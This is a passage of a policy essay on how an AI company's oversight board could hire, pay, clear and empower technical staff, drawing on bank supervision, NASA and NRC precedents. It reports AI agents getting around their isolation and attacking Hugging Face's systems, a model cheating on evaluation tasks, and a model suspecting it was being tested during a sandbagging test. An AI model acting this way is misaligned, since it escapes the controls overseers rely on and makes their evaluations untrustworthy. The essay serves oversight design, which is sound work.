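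| UK AI Security Institute, highest band | $251,000 | $3.8 million | $33.8 million |

On American government pay, the people cost less than a fifth as much, but the total cost of the staff, including computing, falls by only about a third because the computing costs the same. A government that spends $30 million a year on computing saves relatively little by hiring people who can't use it well.

The $30 million a year for computing is the least certain part of the budget. If rerunning 2,000 of a company's test tasks costs $20,000, as in the earlier example, that sum would pay for 1,500 reruns a year, which is more than anyone needs. Most of the money would go to long tests with many AI agents, and to retraining copies of a model to remove its refusals and see what it could do without them. A board whose staff can use the company's own machines for free might need only a few million dollars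 in cash for computing.

The 15 staff members don't all have to cost the same. If five junior members cost $600,000 each, the other ten could cost $1.95 million each within the same $22.5 million. That would still be below the British average for all employees, so the board would need some people who care about more than money.

The rules should set the budget as a fixed sum that rises with inflation and with the market for engineers, not as 0.1 percent of the company's revenue. With a percentage, the engineers would gain whenever the company's models sold well, including the models they were supposed to judge. OpenAI's revenue growth reportedly stalled after GPT-6.2 disappointed customers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*), and staff funded by a percentage would have lost an expected raise because a model sold badly.

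### Why the staff should own no stock

An engineer with $44 million in Anthropic stock loses $440,000 if the price falls by 1 percent, which is more than two years' pay at the General Schedule's ceiling. News of a delayed release could easily cause a drop that large. Most people in that position would try to be honest, and some would succeed, but the directors would have no way to tell whether a favorable memo was honest. American rules already bar auditors from owning any stock in the companies they audit, and an engineer who can delay a product has at least as much influence on the stock price as an auditor does.

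The ban should cover options, shares held by a spouse or dependent children, and stock in competitors, whose owners may gain if the company is delayed. It should also cover stock in any investor whose value depends heavily on the company. Broad index funds are fine. If Anthropic makes up 2 percent of a fund, someone with $1 million in it has $20,000 at stake.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes Class E shares, which go to employees other than the founders and carry votes on certain limited matters but pay nothing. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that founders and employees may together be able to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the contracts of engineers who work for the trust should rule out Class E shares too.

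Cash is the obvious replacement, but it does less to keep people, since they can leave the day after payday. The overseer can defer part of it. Of the assumed $1.5 million, $900,000 might be salary, and the overseer might hold another $300,000 in government bonds and release it after three years. The remaining $300,000 would cover taxes, benefits and recruiting. The release should depend on the date and on whether the engineer has kept the rules on stock and secrecy, not on what happens to the models. Engineers who stood to lose money after an accident would object to everything, and a bonus for each fault found would lead them to report many minor ones. The company should have no say in the release.

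### Selling what recruits already own

A recruit from a listed company can usually sell vested shares before starting, but may have to wait to sell some of them. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading and will let them sell another 35 percent after it reports its 2026 results. Someone who joined the trust's staff soon after that could still hold the other 55 percent. Putting the shares in a blind trust doesn't remove the conflict of interest until the trustee sells them, because the recruit knows which shares went in.

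The company could instead buy the remaining shares from recruits at a fixed price on the day they leave. The stock price would then no longer matter to them. They would still have to trust the company to pay, so it should immediately hand the money to the overseer or a bank. If the company won't do this, a trustee should sell the shares on the first permitted dates, and the recruit should stay out of decisions about the company's models until the last sale. A regulator that oversees five companies could start the recruit on the other four. A board's staff oversee only one company, so a recruit with unsold shares could do little there except build tools and train colleagues.

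OpenAI's shares are harder to sell, since Sam Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026, and employees depend on sales that the company organizes. That gives the company some power over people who have left. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI over safety concerns, refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although he expected to lose stock worth about $1.7 million. After press reports, OpenAI dropped the policy and let him and other former employees keep their shares. An engineer who now checks OpenAI's work shouldn't have to rely on its goodwill. OpenAI's agreement with the Safety and Security Committee could require the company to buy a recruit's vested shares within 90 days, at the price of the most recent organized sale.

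The tax on selling shares can deter recruits. Someone with $10 million in gains would owe about $2.4 million in federal tax, plus state tax. Federal officials who have to sell under ethics rules can get a certificate that postpones the tax if they move the money into government bonds or diversified funds. Staff who work for a company's board can't get one, so some early employees of Anthropic or OpenAI will probably decline the job because of the tax alone.

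The recruit should forfeit unvested shares, and the overseer can replace some of their value with fixed cash payments. Even if a regulator relied on the Justice Department's opinion to let an engineer keep the shares, the law on financial interests would still bar the engineer from examining the company, which was the reason for the hire.

### Would people do it for less?

Some people would accept lower pay to do this work. The AI Security Institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist, and Jade Leung came from OpenAI to be its chief technology officer. Both could surely have earned far more at a company. Paul Christiano left OpenAI for nonprofit and government work, and Daniel Kokotajlo was ready to give up $1.7 million to be able to speak freely. Thousands of Anthropic employees are now rich enough to stop working for money, so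 more people than ever could probably afford to take a government salary.

Britain's institute relied on pay as well as mission. It used the talent allowance to roughly double ordinary civil service salaries before it got its 100 technical staff. Other parts of the British government had less success recruiting. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that about half of the digital and data posts the civil service had advertised the year before went unfilled.

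People who come for the mission also leave when they stop believing in it. In February 2025, 21 employees of what had been the US Digital Service, a White House team of technologists, resigned together because they objected to what the new administration wanted them to do. But many of the people who left the Securities and Exchange Commission around 2000 left because of pay. An overseer can lose engineers for either reason, and good pay only helps with the second.

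Low pay also narrows the pool of applicants, mainly to people who are already wealthy and those most worried about AI. A staff made up only of worried people would find it hard to persuade managers or skeptical directors that a warning was based on evidence. A board that pays $1.5 million can also hire good security engineers who need the income and have no particular opinion about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

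A board has little reason to economize on pay, since the whole staff would cost about 0.1 percent of the company's revenue. A regulator usually can't set its own pay scale, but it can copy Britain's allowance where the law permits, borrow people from universities, and offer terms of two or three years. That is about as long as many well-paid people will accept a large pay cut.

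## Security clearance and access to company secrets

An engineer who takes the job still needs two separate permissions to see secret material. The government grants a security clearance, which is its finding that a person may be given classified information up to a stated level. The company decides who may see its models, code, logs and internal messages. Neither permission substitutes for the other, so a retired general with a top-secret clearance has no right to read OpenAI's logs.

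Most oversight of an AI company requires only the company's permission, not a security clearance. This includes recounting GPT-6 Astra's flags, reading transcripts, and timing how long someone takes to stop a misbehaving agent.

### Work that needs a clearance

The clearest case for security clearance is testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. A tester has to know which answers are right, and American law treats nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment anyone, even a private citizen working alone, writes it down. Anthropic has worked on this with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The agency's staff began testing Claude in a classified setting in 2024.

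Only some of the work of testing for biological, chemical and hacking risks requires a security clearance. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given early versions of its o3 model to the American and British government institutes and to private testers. Private testers can learn a great deal from published science, but only people with clearance can compare a model's answers with what governments know about past weapons programs.

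An overseer may also want to know who is trying to steal the company's models, and some of the best evidence will be in classified intelligence reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have both supplied models for classified government work, and a director without a clearance can't check how a model behaves on a military network.

### Getting a clearance

Nobody can apply for a clearance on their own behalf. In the United States the process goes like this:

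1. A federal agency, or a contractor that the government has approved for classified work, decides that a job requires access and sponsors the candidate.
2. The candidate, who must be a US citizen, fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use.
3. Investigators check the answers against records. For a top-secret clearance they also interview the candidate and people who know them.
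4. Officials weigh the results against 13 published guidelines, on matters such as foreign influence, money problems and honesty.
5. The new holder signs a secrecy agreement. Automatic checks of criminal and financial records continue afterwards, and the holder may see only what the job requires.

Security clearances have three levels, confidential, secret and top secret, based on how much damage a leak could do. Seeing some intelligence requires further approval, and the Energy Department has its own clearances for nuclear weapon design. A non-citizen with rare expertise can occasionally get limited access, up to the secret level.

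Top-secret clearances took about eight months on average in late 2024, and secret clearances took a little over half as long. The wait has probably shortened since then, because the government cut its backlog in 2025. Some people also get a temporary clearance within weeks. Even so, a company could release two models while an engineer waits for clearance.

In Britain, too, the sponsor must be a government department or a company working for one. UK Security Vetting, part of the Cabinet Office, carries out the checks. Security Check clearance gives regular access to secret material and normally requires five years' residence in Britain. Developed Vetting, which the engineers at Huawei's centre held, covers top-secret material and normally requires ten. Holders don't have to be British, though some posts are open only to citizens. The agency aims to finish most Security Checks within 25 working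 days and most Developed Vetting within 95, but it missed its targets badly in 2021 and 2022.

### Foreign-born researchers and private boards

These rules exclude many of the best candidates. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 only 37 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in the United States, slightly fewer than in China. Many of the rest have since become citizens and can be sponsored for a clearance, but having parents in China may delay or prevent it.

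A board that required clearances for all 15 of its engineers might rule out half the people it most wanted to hire. It would do better to seek clearances for two or three and hire the rest without regard to nationality. Britain's AI Security Institute does roughly this. In its job advertisements, it has required a basic background check, preferred people eligible for the lowest formal clearance, and required more only for particular posts.

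A private board can't sponsor even those two or three engineers for clearances, because bodies like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) are not government agencies or contractors. If the company has approval for classified work, it could sponsor the engineers, but then its own security office would handle the paperwork and could drop the sponsorship.

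Being a director doesn't guarantee access either. At an American company with approval for classified work, the chair of the board and the most senior manager must have clearances, but the company can formally exclude the other directors from classified information. A safety committee could therefore be responsible for a model on a military network without being allowed to know how it behaves there.

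A government agency, such as the US testing center, could sponsor a few of the overseer's engineers as consultants, which is probably the most practical option. The overseer can also look for people who held a clearance in their last job. The US government can usually reactivate a clearance up to two years after someone leaves such a job, though a sponsor still has to request it. Some overseers may already have a cleared member. Chris Stubbs, one of Anthropic's trustees, belongs to JASON, most of whose members hold clearances. But a trustee who learns a secret can't repeat it to uncleared colleagues, who would have to rely on his word when they vote. The agency should therefore agree in advance to write an unclassified conclusion that everybody can read.

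### Losing a clearance

The threat of losing a clearance gave the engineers at Huawei's centre a reason to be honest, but a government can also revoke a clearance to punish unwelcome advice. J. Robert Oppenheimer had advised the US government against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

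Americans who lose a clearance can appeal within the government, but courts have been reluctant to interfere. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals couldn't review whether the Navy had been right to deny a worker's clearance. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election, and ordered the suspension of clearances held by his colleagues at SentinelOne, a security company. Krebs resigned from the company a week later. Federal judges have set some limits by blocking similar orders against several law firms. Britain has an independent appeals panel, but it only makes recommendations, and job applicants can't use it.

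An overseer should guarantee in its contracts that an engineer who loses a clearance moves to unclassified work at the same pay. It should also have at least two cleared engineers, so that losing one doesn't end its classified work. Having extra cleared engineers wouldn't help against a mass suspension like the one at SentinelOne.

### How secrecy delayed OTA's report

Anyone who writes a report using classified information has to let the government review it before publication. Although Ashton Carter had access to classified studies for his 1984 paper on missile defense, he wrote an unclassified paper, so the Pentagon could dispute it but couldn't block its publication.

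The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had more trouble with a larger study of the same program. It finished the classified version in 1987, and the Pentagon reviewed it to decide what could be released. The public version, *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software*, came out in the spring of 1988 without most of the analysis of how an enemy could attack the defenses. By then Congress had approved the program's funding for the year.

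Members of Congress could read the classified version, but most of the outside scientists who might have found mistakes in it couldn't. The Pentagon may have been right that the missing material would have helped the Soviet Union, but it was also running the program, so it was deciding what its own critics could read.

The report's best-known finding was a significant probability that the system's software would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. OTA could publish that finding because it didn't depend on secrets. An AI overseer's staff should likewise put as much as possible in an unclassified memo, keep the classified part in a short annex, and agree on a deadline for the review before they start.

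### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The company's own process for granting access will matter more often than security clearance. The best recent evidence of how that process works comes from outside researchers whom AI companies have embedded as assessors. They don't work for the board, but a board's engineers would need much the same access.

The nonprofit METR tried the idea first. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR researcher spent three weeks in March testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The researcher found weaknesses that someone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would probably have missed, and Anthropic fixed one of them within 24 hours.

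That summer METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days on site at OpenAI, instead of the planned two, investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had to review about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. At ten seconds each, the entries alone would have taken one person more than 3,300 hours, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure.

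In September Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The same month Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

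On November 16, OpenAI announced the first four assessors. The table draws on their announcements and on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Organization | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
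| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions for access. Transluce's staff work at OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices, and OpenAI approves each person beforehand. They can use a few models, including at least one kept for internal use, and read the models' raw notes. They also get selected tests and a large number of old transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

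Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. OpenAI had asked for some of this in September, when its principles for outside assessors included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

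Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the SSC. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee, which will receive the unredacted report. That gives the committee evidence it would otherwise lack. But if Transluce says it needs a certain log and OpenAI disagrees, a committee without engineers has to trust one or the other.

The tightest restrictions are on conversations. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's team may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, NPR reported. Apollo can't publish what an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The confirmation rule helps keep rumors out of the report, but an engineer worried about a manager's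 project is unlikely to mention it if OpenAI has to hear about the conversation first.

### "Employee-like" access

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack. This is a serious gap because people often mention something odd, such as the agents' improvised message board, in a chat channel long before anyone writes a report about it.

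Transluce said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In early December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so much that Apollo couldn't determine whether the models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors may ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. This is a good defense of a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had let in four credible groups but still thought the company appeared to be retreating from that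 promise.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture.

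Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a second arrangement, in which Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture earns money by helping clients deploy AI, so it has more reason than a nonprofit to stay on good terms with developers.

Even under Anthropic's terms, the public learned less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A board's own engineers would avoid this problem, because they can put the evidence in a memo that never leaves the company.

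### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

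Korbak, Wang and Balesni disputed this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC and two other bodies. They wrote that they didn't believe they had exceeded what their jobs allowed in dealing with outsiders. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies at the time, and he tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

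Wang, by contrast, had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and the letter says the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. All three denied being the source of a press leak about new model designs.

OpenAI may know things that aren't in the letter, and outsiders can't settle the matter without the evidence from its investigation. But if the company was writing its rules during the Hugging Face investigation, even a careful employee couldn't have been sure of following them. OpenAI has a written policy on raising concerns, which bans retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies, including the California Attorney General's Office. It's less clear how that policy would apply to someone whose job is to answer METR's questions.

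The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. One page would probably be enough if it named the organizations, listed what employees may share freely, and specified who approves anything else and how quickly. The company should also state in writing that the overseer's own engineers count as insiders. Otherwise, employees who remember what happened in October may refuse to talk to them.

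### From summaries to live logs

Staff don't need full access for every question, but what they learn depends heavily on how much they can see. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes two problems that someone who saw only the scores would have missed. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could do tasks that take a person about 13 hours. People who reviewed the runs then found that the model had cheated on some of them, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead to restrictions. The model answered correctly, but in 52 percent of those runs its notes showed clear signs that it suspected a test.

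The list below runs from what directors already get to what only employees normally see. Each level includes the ones above it.

| Level | What the staff see | What the company may restrict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summaries and briefings | Nothing |
| 2 | Full test and incident reports, and a list of all test runs, including discarded ones | Legal advice, but not the facts it was about |
| 3 | Transcripts, models' notes, prompts and scoring code | Customers' names |
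| 4 | The release model and earlier versions, to test themselves | The location: company machines only |
| 5 | Source code, training records and internal messages about safety | Copies, and messages about private personnel matters |
| 6 | Live logs and monitoring alerts, without the power to change them | Access during an active break-in, for up to 24 hours |

A board's staff should have standing access to the first three levels and get access to the others on request. They should also have access to level 6 in the weeks before a release and after any serious incident. Outside assessors might start at level 3 and ask for more, as Transluce does.

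Only one named executive, such as the head of security, should be able to refuse a request for access. The refusal should be in writing and give a specific reason. If the executive misses the one-day deadline in the draft clause for boards, the request should count as approved. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar default for embedded assessors, who would get access unless the company has a specific reason to deny it. "Commercially sensitive" shouldn't be enough reason to refuse a board's engineers, who would be bound by the same secrecy rules as employees.

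Appeals should go to the committee or the trustees, as they do under that clause, and no company manager should have a vote. A regulator's staff should be able to go to court. None of these bodies can overrule the government on classified material, so in those cases the staff should tell the overseer that something is missing and how much it matters to the decision.

Companies have good reasons to worry about the deeper levels of access, because an engineer who reads training code learns things that a competitor would pay for. Other industries handle this with ordinary precautions. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room and can read a bank's systems but not change them. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer and can't take a copy away. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with strict limits on where they can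 work next could be less of a risk than employees, who may be able to move straight to a competitor.

The legal risk is harder to remove. A federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with a staff memo on a dangerous model. Managers may therefore argue against putting warnings in writing. The committee should reject that argument because it can't act on unwritten warnings.

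## Getting a finding to the people who decide

Written warnings can reach the right people and still change nothing. Silicon Valley Bank had received dozens from its supervisors before it failed on March 10, 2023. An overseer's technical staff need a procedure that requires a decision on each finding by a fixed date, and a way to learn whether anyone carried out the decision.

### Thirty-one open findings

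The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The Fed blamed the bank's directors and managers first, but also concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had done too little to make it fix the weaknesses they found.

The Federal Reserve counted 54 formal findings that supervisors had issued since 2019, of which 31 were still open when the bank failed. That was triple the average for similar banks, according to CCUL, a credit union association. Six of the 31 concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors withdrawing their money, and had been open since November 2, 2021. In three more, from May 2022, supervisors criticized the board, the risk managers and the internal auditors. They didn't issue a finding on how the bank modeled interest-rate risk until November 2022.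 About half of the 31 concerned computer systems, data and suppliers. Those may all have been correct, but a director reading the list could easily have missed the problems that would close the bank.

In the autumn of 2021, supervisors had considered rating the bank's governance deficient. They held back because another team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier, and they thought they needed more evidence. They downgraded the bank on August 17, 2022, which should normally have led to a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action that sets out what a bank must fix. Nearly seven months later the memorandum was still a draft, because several offices had to agree on the text and were considering whether to wait for the results of further examinations.

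On December 1, 2022, the supervisory team sent senior officials a memo identifying liquidity as the bank's greatest exposure in a recession. Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and the bonds the bank might have to sell to cover withdrawals had lost much of their value. The review's description of the memo does not mention any options or a request for a decision.

Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to prove more before acting. In 2021 they warned the bank to expect a memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it. Faster action might not have saved the bank, since the supervisors had underestimated the danger. But they had identified its liquidity problem 16 months before it failed, which was enough time to force a decision.

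### From trigger to follow-up

An AI company's overseer could write the following procedure into the same rules that give its staff access to documents.

1. The company notifies the staff within 24 hours of any event on a fixed list. The list should include a model getting around its isolation, a monitor failing, an AI agent causing an outage, and anyone deciding not to stop suspicious activity. The company must also give notice before it restarts work that an incident interrupted.
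2. If the event looks serious, the staff send the overseer a memo of at most two pages with the finding, their confidence in it, the options, and the date by which the overseer has to choose.
3. The company replies in writing within two working days. It can accept the finding and give a date for the repair, dispute it with evidence, or ask the overseer to accept the risk.
4. The overseer records its decision and its reasons.
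5. On a date set in the decision, the staff check the repair themselves and report what they found.

The fourth step has a precedent at the US Food and Drug Administration's drug center. A decision-maker there who goes against a recommendation must explain why in a memo, as Harrison reported in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (2018), a review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

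A memo's finding belongs in its first sentence. In January 2003 a piece of foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers showed managers a slide about the damage. Its last line showed that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces used in the tests they had relied on. The accident investigators thought a senior manager could easily read that slide without realizing that it concerned a threat to the crew's lives. Columbia broke up during reentry, and all seven astronauts died.

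Staff should state their confidence in a finding as a number. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. A director who read the same phrase in a finding about an AI model would also have to guess the odds.

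The memo must also state what happens if the overseer hasn't decided by the deadline. For a serious finding, the release or test should stay on hold. In the invented example at the start, the average loss from approving a model that the staff objected to would be about four times the loss from halting it (0.3 × 10 = 3, compared with 0.7 × 1 = 0.7), even though the staff would be wrong about seven times in ten. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors felt they had to be much surer than that before acting.

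Following up can take years. In October 2010, the NRC's inspector general audited one of the agency's procedures, made eight recommendations and asked for a reply within 30 days. His office closed the last recommendation four years later (Dingbaum, 2014, *Status of Recommendations*). An AI overseer can't wait that long, but it could also keep each recommendation open until the auditors are satisfied. A company's word that it has fixed something isn't enough, since most of Microsoft's first urgent fixes failed its committee's checks.

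### NASA's technical authority

During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked three times for pictures of the damaged wing, and the mission's managers never obtained them. The shuttle program was responsible for its own costs and schedule, and could also waive its own technical requirements. In August 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA give control of those requirements to a separate technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only that authority would be able to grant waivers.

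NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer in 2005, and he delegated it to named engineers, each responsible for a system or specialty. A new administrator soon passed much of it to the heads of engineering at NASA's field centers. Safety and medical officers have similar powers. If a program manager and a technical authority disagree, each can take the dispute up a separate chain of command, as far as the administrator if necessary. This later arrangement is probably less independent than the accident board wanted, because a center's director also wants to win work from the programs. But it has lasted, and Harrison listed the separation of technical from program authority among NASA's best practices.

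Its best-known test came in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin was right, since most risky launches succeed. Unlike in 2003, the objection reached the person in charge before the launch, and he had to answer it. All 22 shuttle flights after Columbia brought their crews home, though much of the credit belongs to redesigned tanks and inspections in orbit.

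An AI overseer could give the head of its technical staff a limited version of this power, letting them hold a release or a restart for up to 72 hours while the committee meets. The committee would still decide, but managers couldn't go ahead before it did.

### When the engineers disagree with each other

A staff of 15 will sometimes disagree about a finding, and the head may be wrong. The NRC has two formal procedures for such disagreements. An employee can file a non-concurrence to object to a draft, or a differing professional opinion to object to a position the agency has already adopted.

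The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) describes how non-concurrence worked. The employee wrote the objection on a form, and the employee's supervisor added comments. The manager responsible for the draft then recorded what the agency had done about the objection. The form went with the draft to the signing official, who could sign the draft or send it back. An objection could reach the commissioners. In one paper proposing changes to reactor inspections, for example, the NRC staff told them that it had considered a non-concurrence.

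The second procedure is more like an appeal. Under a directive from the NRC (2023), a panel of employees who know the subject reviews the objection and reports to a senior official, usually the head of an office or region. That official must make a decision, give reasons for it, and set dates for any follow-up. The employee can appeal the decision to the agency's top manager or, in some cases, the commissioners. Using the procedure doesn't affect the employee's separate right to go to the inspector general or Congress.

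Nobody seems to have published how often these objections change an outcome. A panel convened by the NRC (2002) reviewed all 47 differing views and opinions filed since 1994 and recommended awards for two employees whose objections had changed and improved decisions. That is 4 percent at minimum, because the panel was looking for people the agency had overlooked, and six others had already been recognized. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004. Of the nine filers who answered its survey, seven thought the process had added value to the final decision.

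An objector can also persuade reviewers without changing the decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists article *NRC's Decision Making*, subtitled "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong", describes a case in which a panel found fault with the risk analysis behind permission to leave an emergency generator out of service. Objectors don't always want stricter rules. The group's *Obstruction of Injustice* describes an NRC employee who argued that five violations cited at a Nebraska plant in 2017 had no basis in the regulations, and a panel agreed.

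People who filed non-concurrences were less happy. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes an internal survey in which three-quarters of them reported poor performance reviews afterwards and only 32 percent thought managers had fully considered their views. The blog Nuke Power Talk (2014) relayed the fair objection that very few people responded, and that unhappy people were the most likely to respond. The inspector general's auditors had earlier found three people whose ratings fell right after they filed, but nothing in the appraisals linked the two. Still, even unjustified fear can keep people from speaking up. Across the agency, 18 percent of employees worried that filing a differing professional opinion could hurt their careers, and another 46 percent weren't sure.

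The procedures were also slow. Harrison collected more than 400 complaints and found that objectors mostly doubted the process worked, while the managers who decided the cases mostly thought it took too much effort. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors, urged the NRC to resolve more disputes early and match the effort to the safety stakes. In March 2026 the agency cut its target for a differing professional opinion from 135 working days to 11 to 21, and for a non-concurrence from 59 to 11 to 15, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Reviewers now work on nothing else until they finish. Two trials took 7.5 days on average, which is encouraging but is weak evidence about hard cases.

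Even 11 days is too long before most AI releases. A simpler rule would let any staff member attach a one-page dissent to a memo, and the head couldn't edit or remove the dissent. The committee would read both on the same day.

### Who knew what before the Hugging Face attack

The table traces the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The dates come from Not For Private Gain and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The last column assumes a technical staff with the notification rights described above.

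| Date | Who knew what | What the staff could have told the SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Models in training are getting around their isolation |
| June 27 | Responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised against stopping it | The company has decided to continue, and its reasons |
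| July 4 | Agents crashed an internal server; the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board | The crash and the May sightings may have the same cause |
| July 7 | The company resumed its cyber evaluations | The company is restarting before anyone has explained the agents' behavior |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible | Nothing that could have prevented the attack |

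Hugging Face announced an attack by AI agents on July 16. OpenAI asked whether it was among those affected, as the software developer Willison noted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). OpenAI did not realize until July 20 that the agents were its own.

The most useful thing a separate staff could have done was to put the signs together. The people in charge on July 5 didn't know what another team had seen in May. Engineers who received every notice would have had both facts, and might have sent the committee a memo like this one, in which the confidence figure is invented:

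> **To the Safety and Security Committee, July 5.** Agents under test have been getting around their isolation since May, and yesterday they crashed a server. We are 70 percent confident that patching the server won't stop them, because nobody has explained why they do it. The evaluations will stay paused until the committee chooses one of three options: (A) resume after the patch, (B) resume with a monitor on every run and someone on duty who can stop the run, or (C) wait for an explanation, which may take weeks.

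Option B might have been enough. OpenAI wasn't running its monitors on these evaluations. The company later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

This memo is much easier to write now than it would have been in July. In May, the message board was one oddity among many, and a staff might have filed the notice and forgotten it. The staff would have had a better chance of success between July 4 and July 7, when there was a crash to explain and a restart to approve. The SSC's role before the attack isn't public, though OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

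OpenAI has since changed its rules so that, for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That puts the burden of proof in the right place. OpenAI's summary of the changes doesn't mention whether the committee is told about such alerts.

### Confidential, shared or public

The same memo can stay with the committee, go to a second body as well, or become public.

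| Who reads it | What this protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
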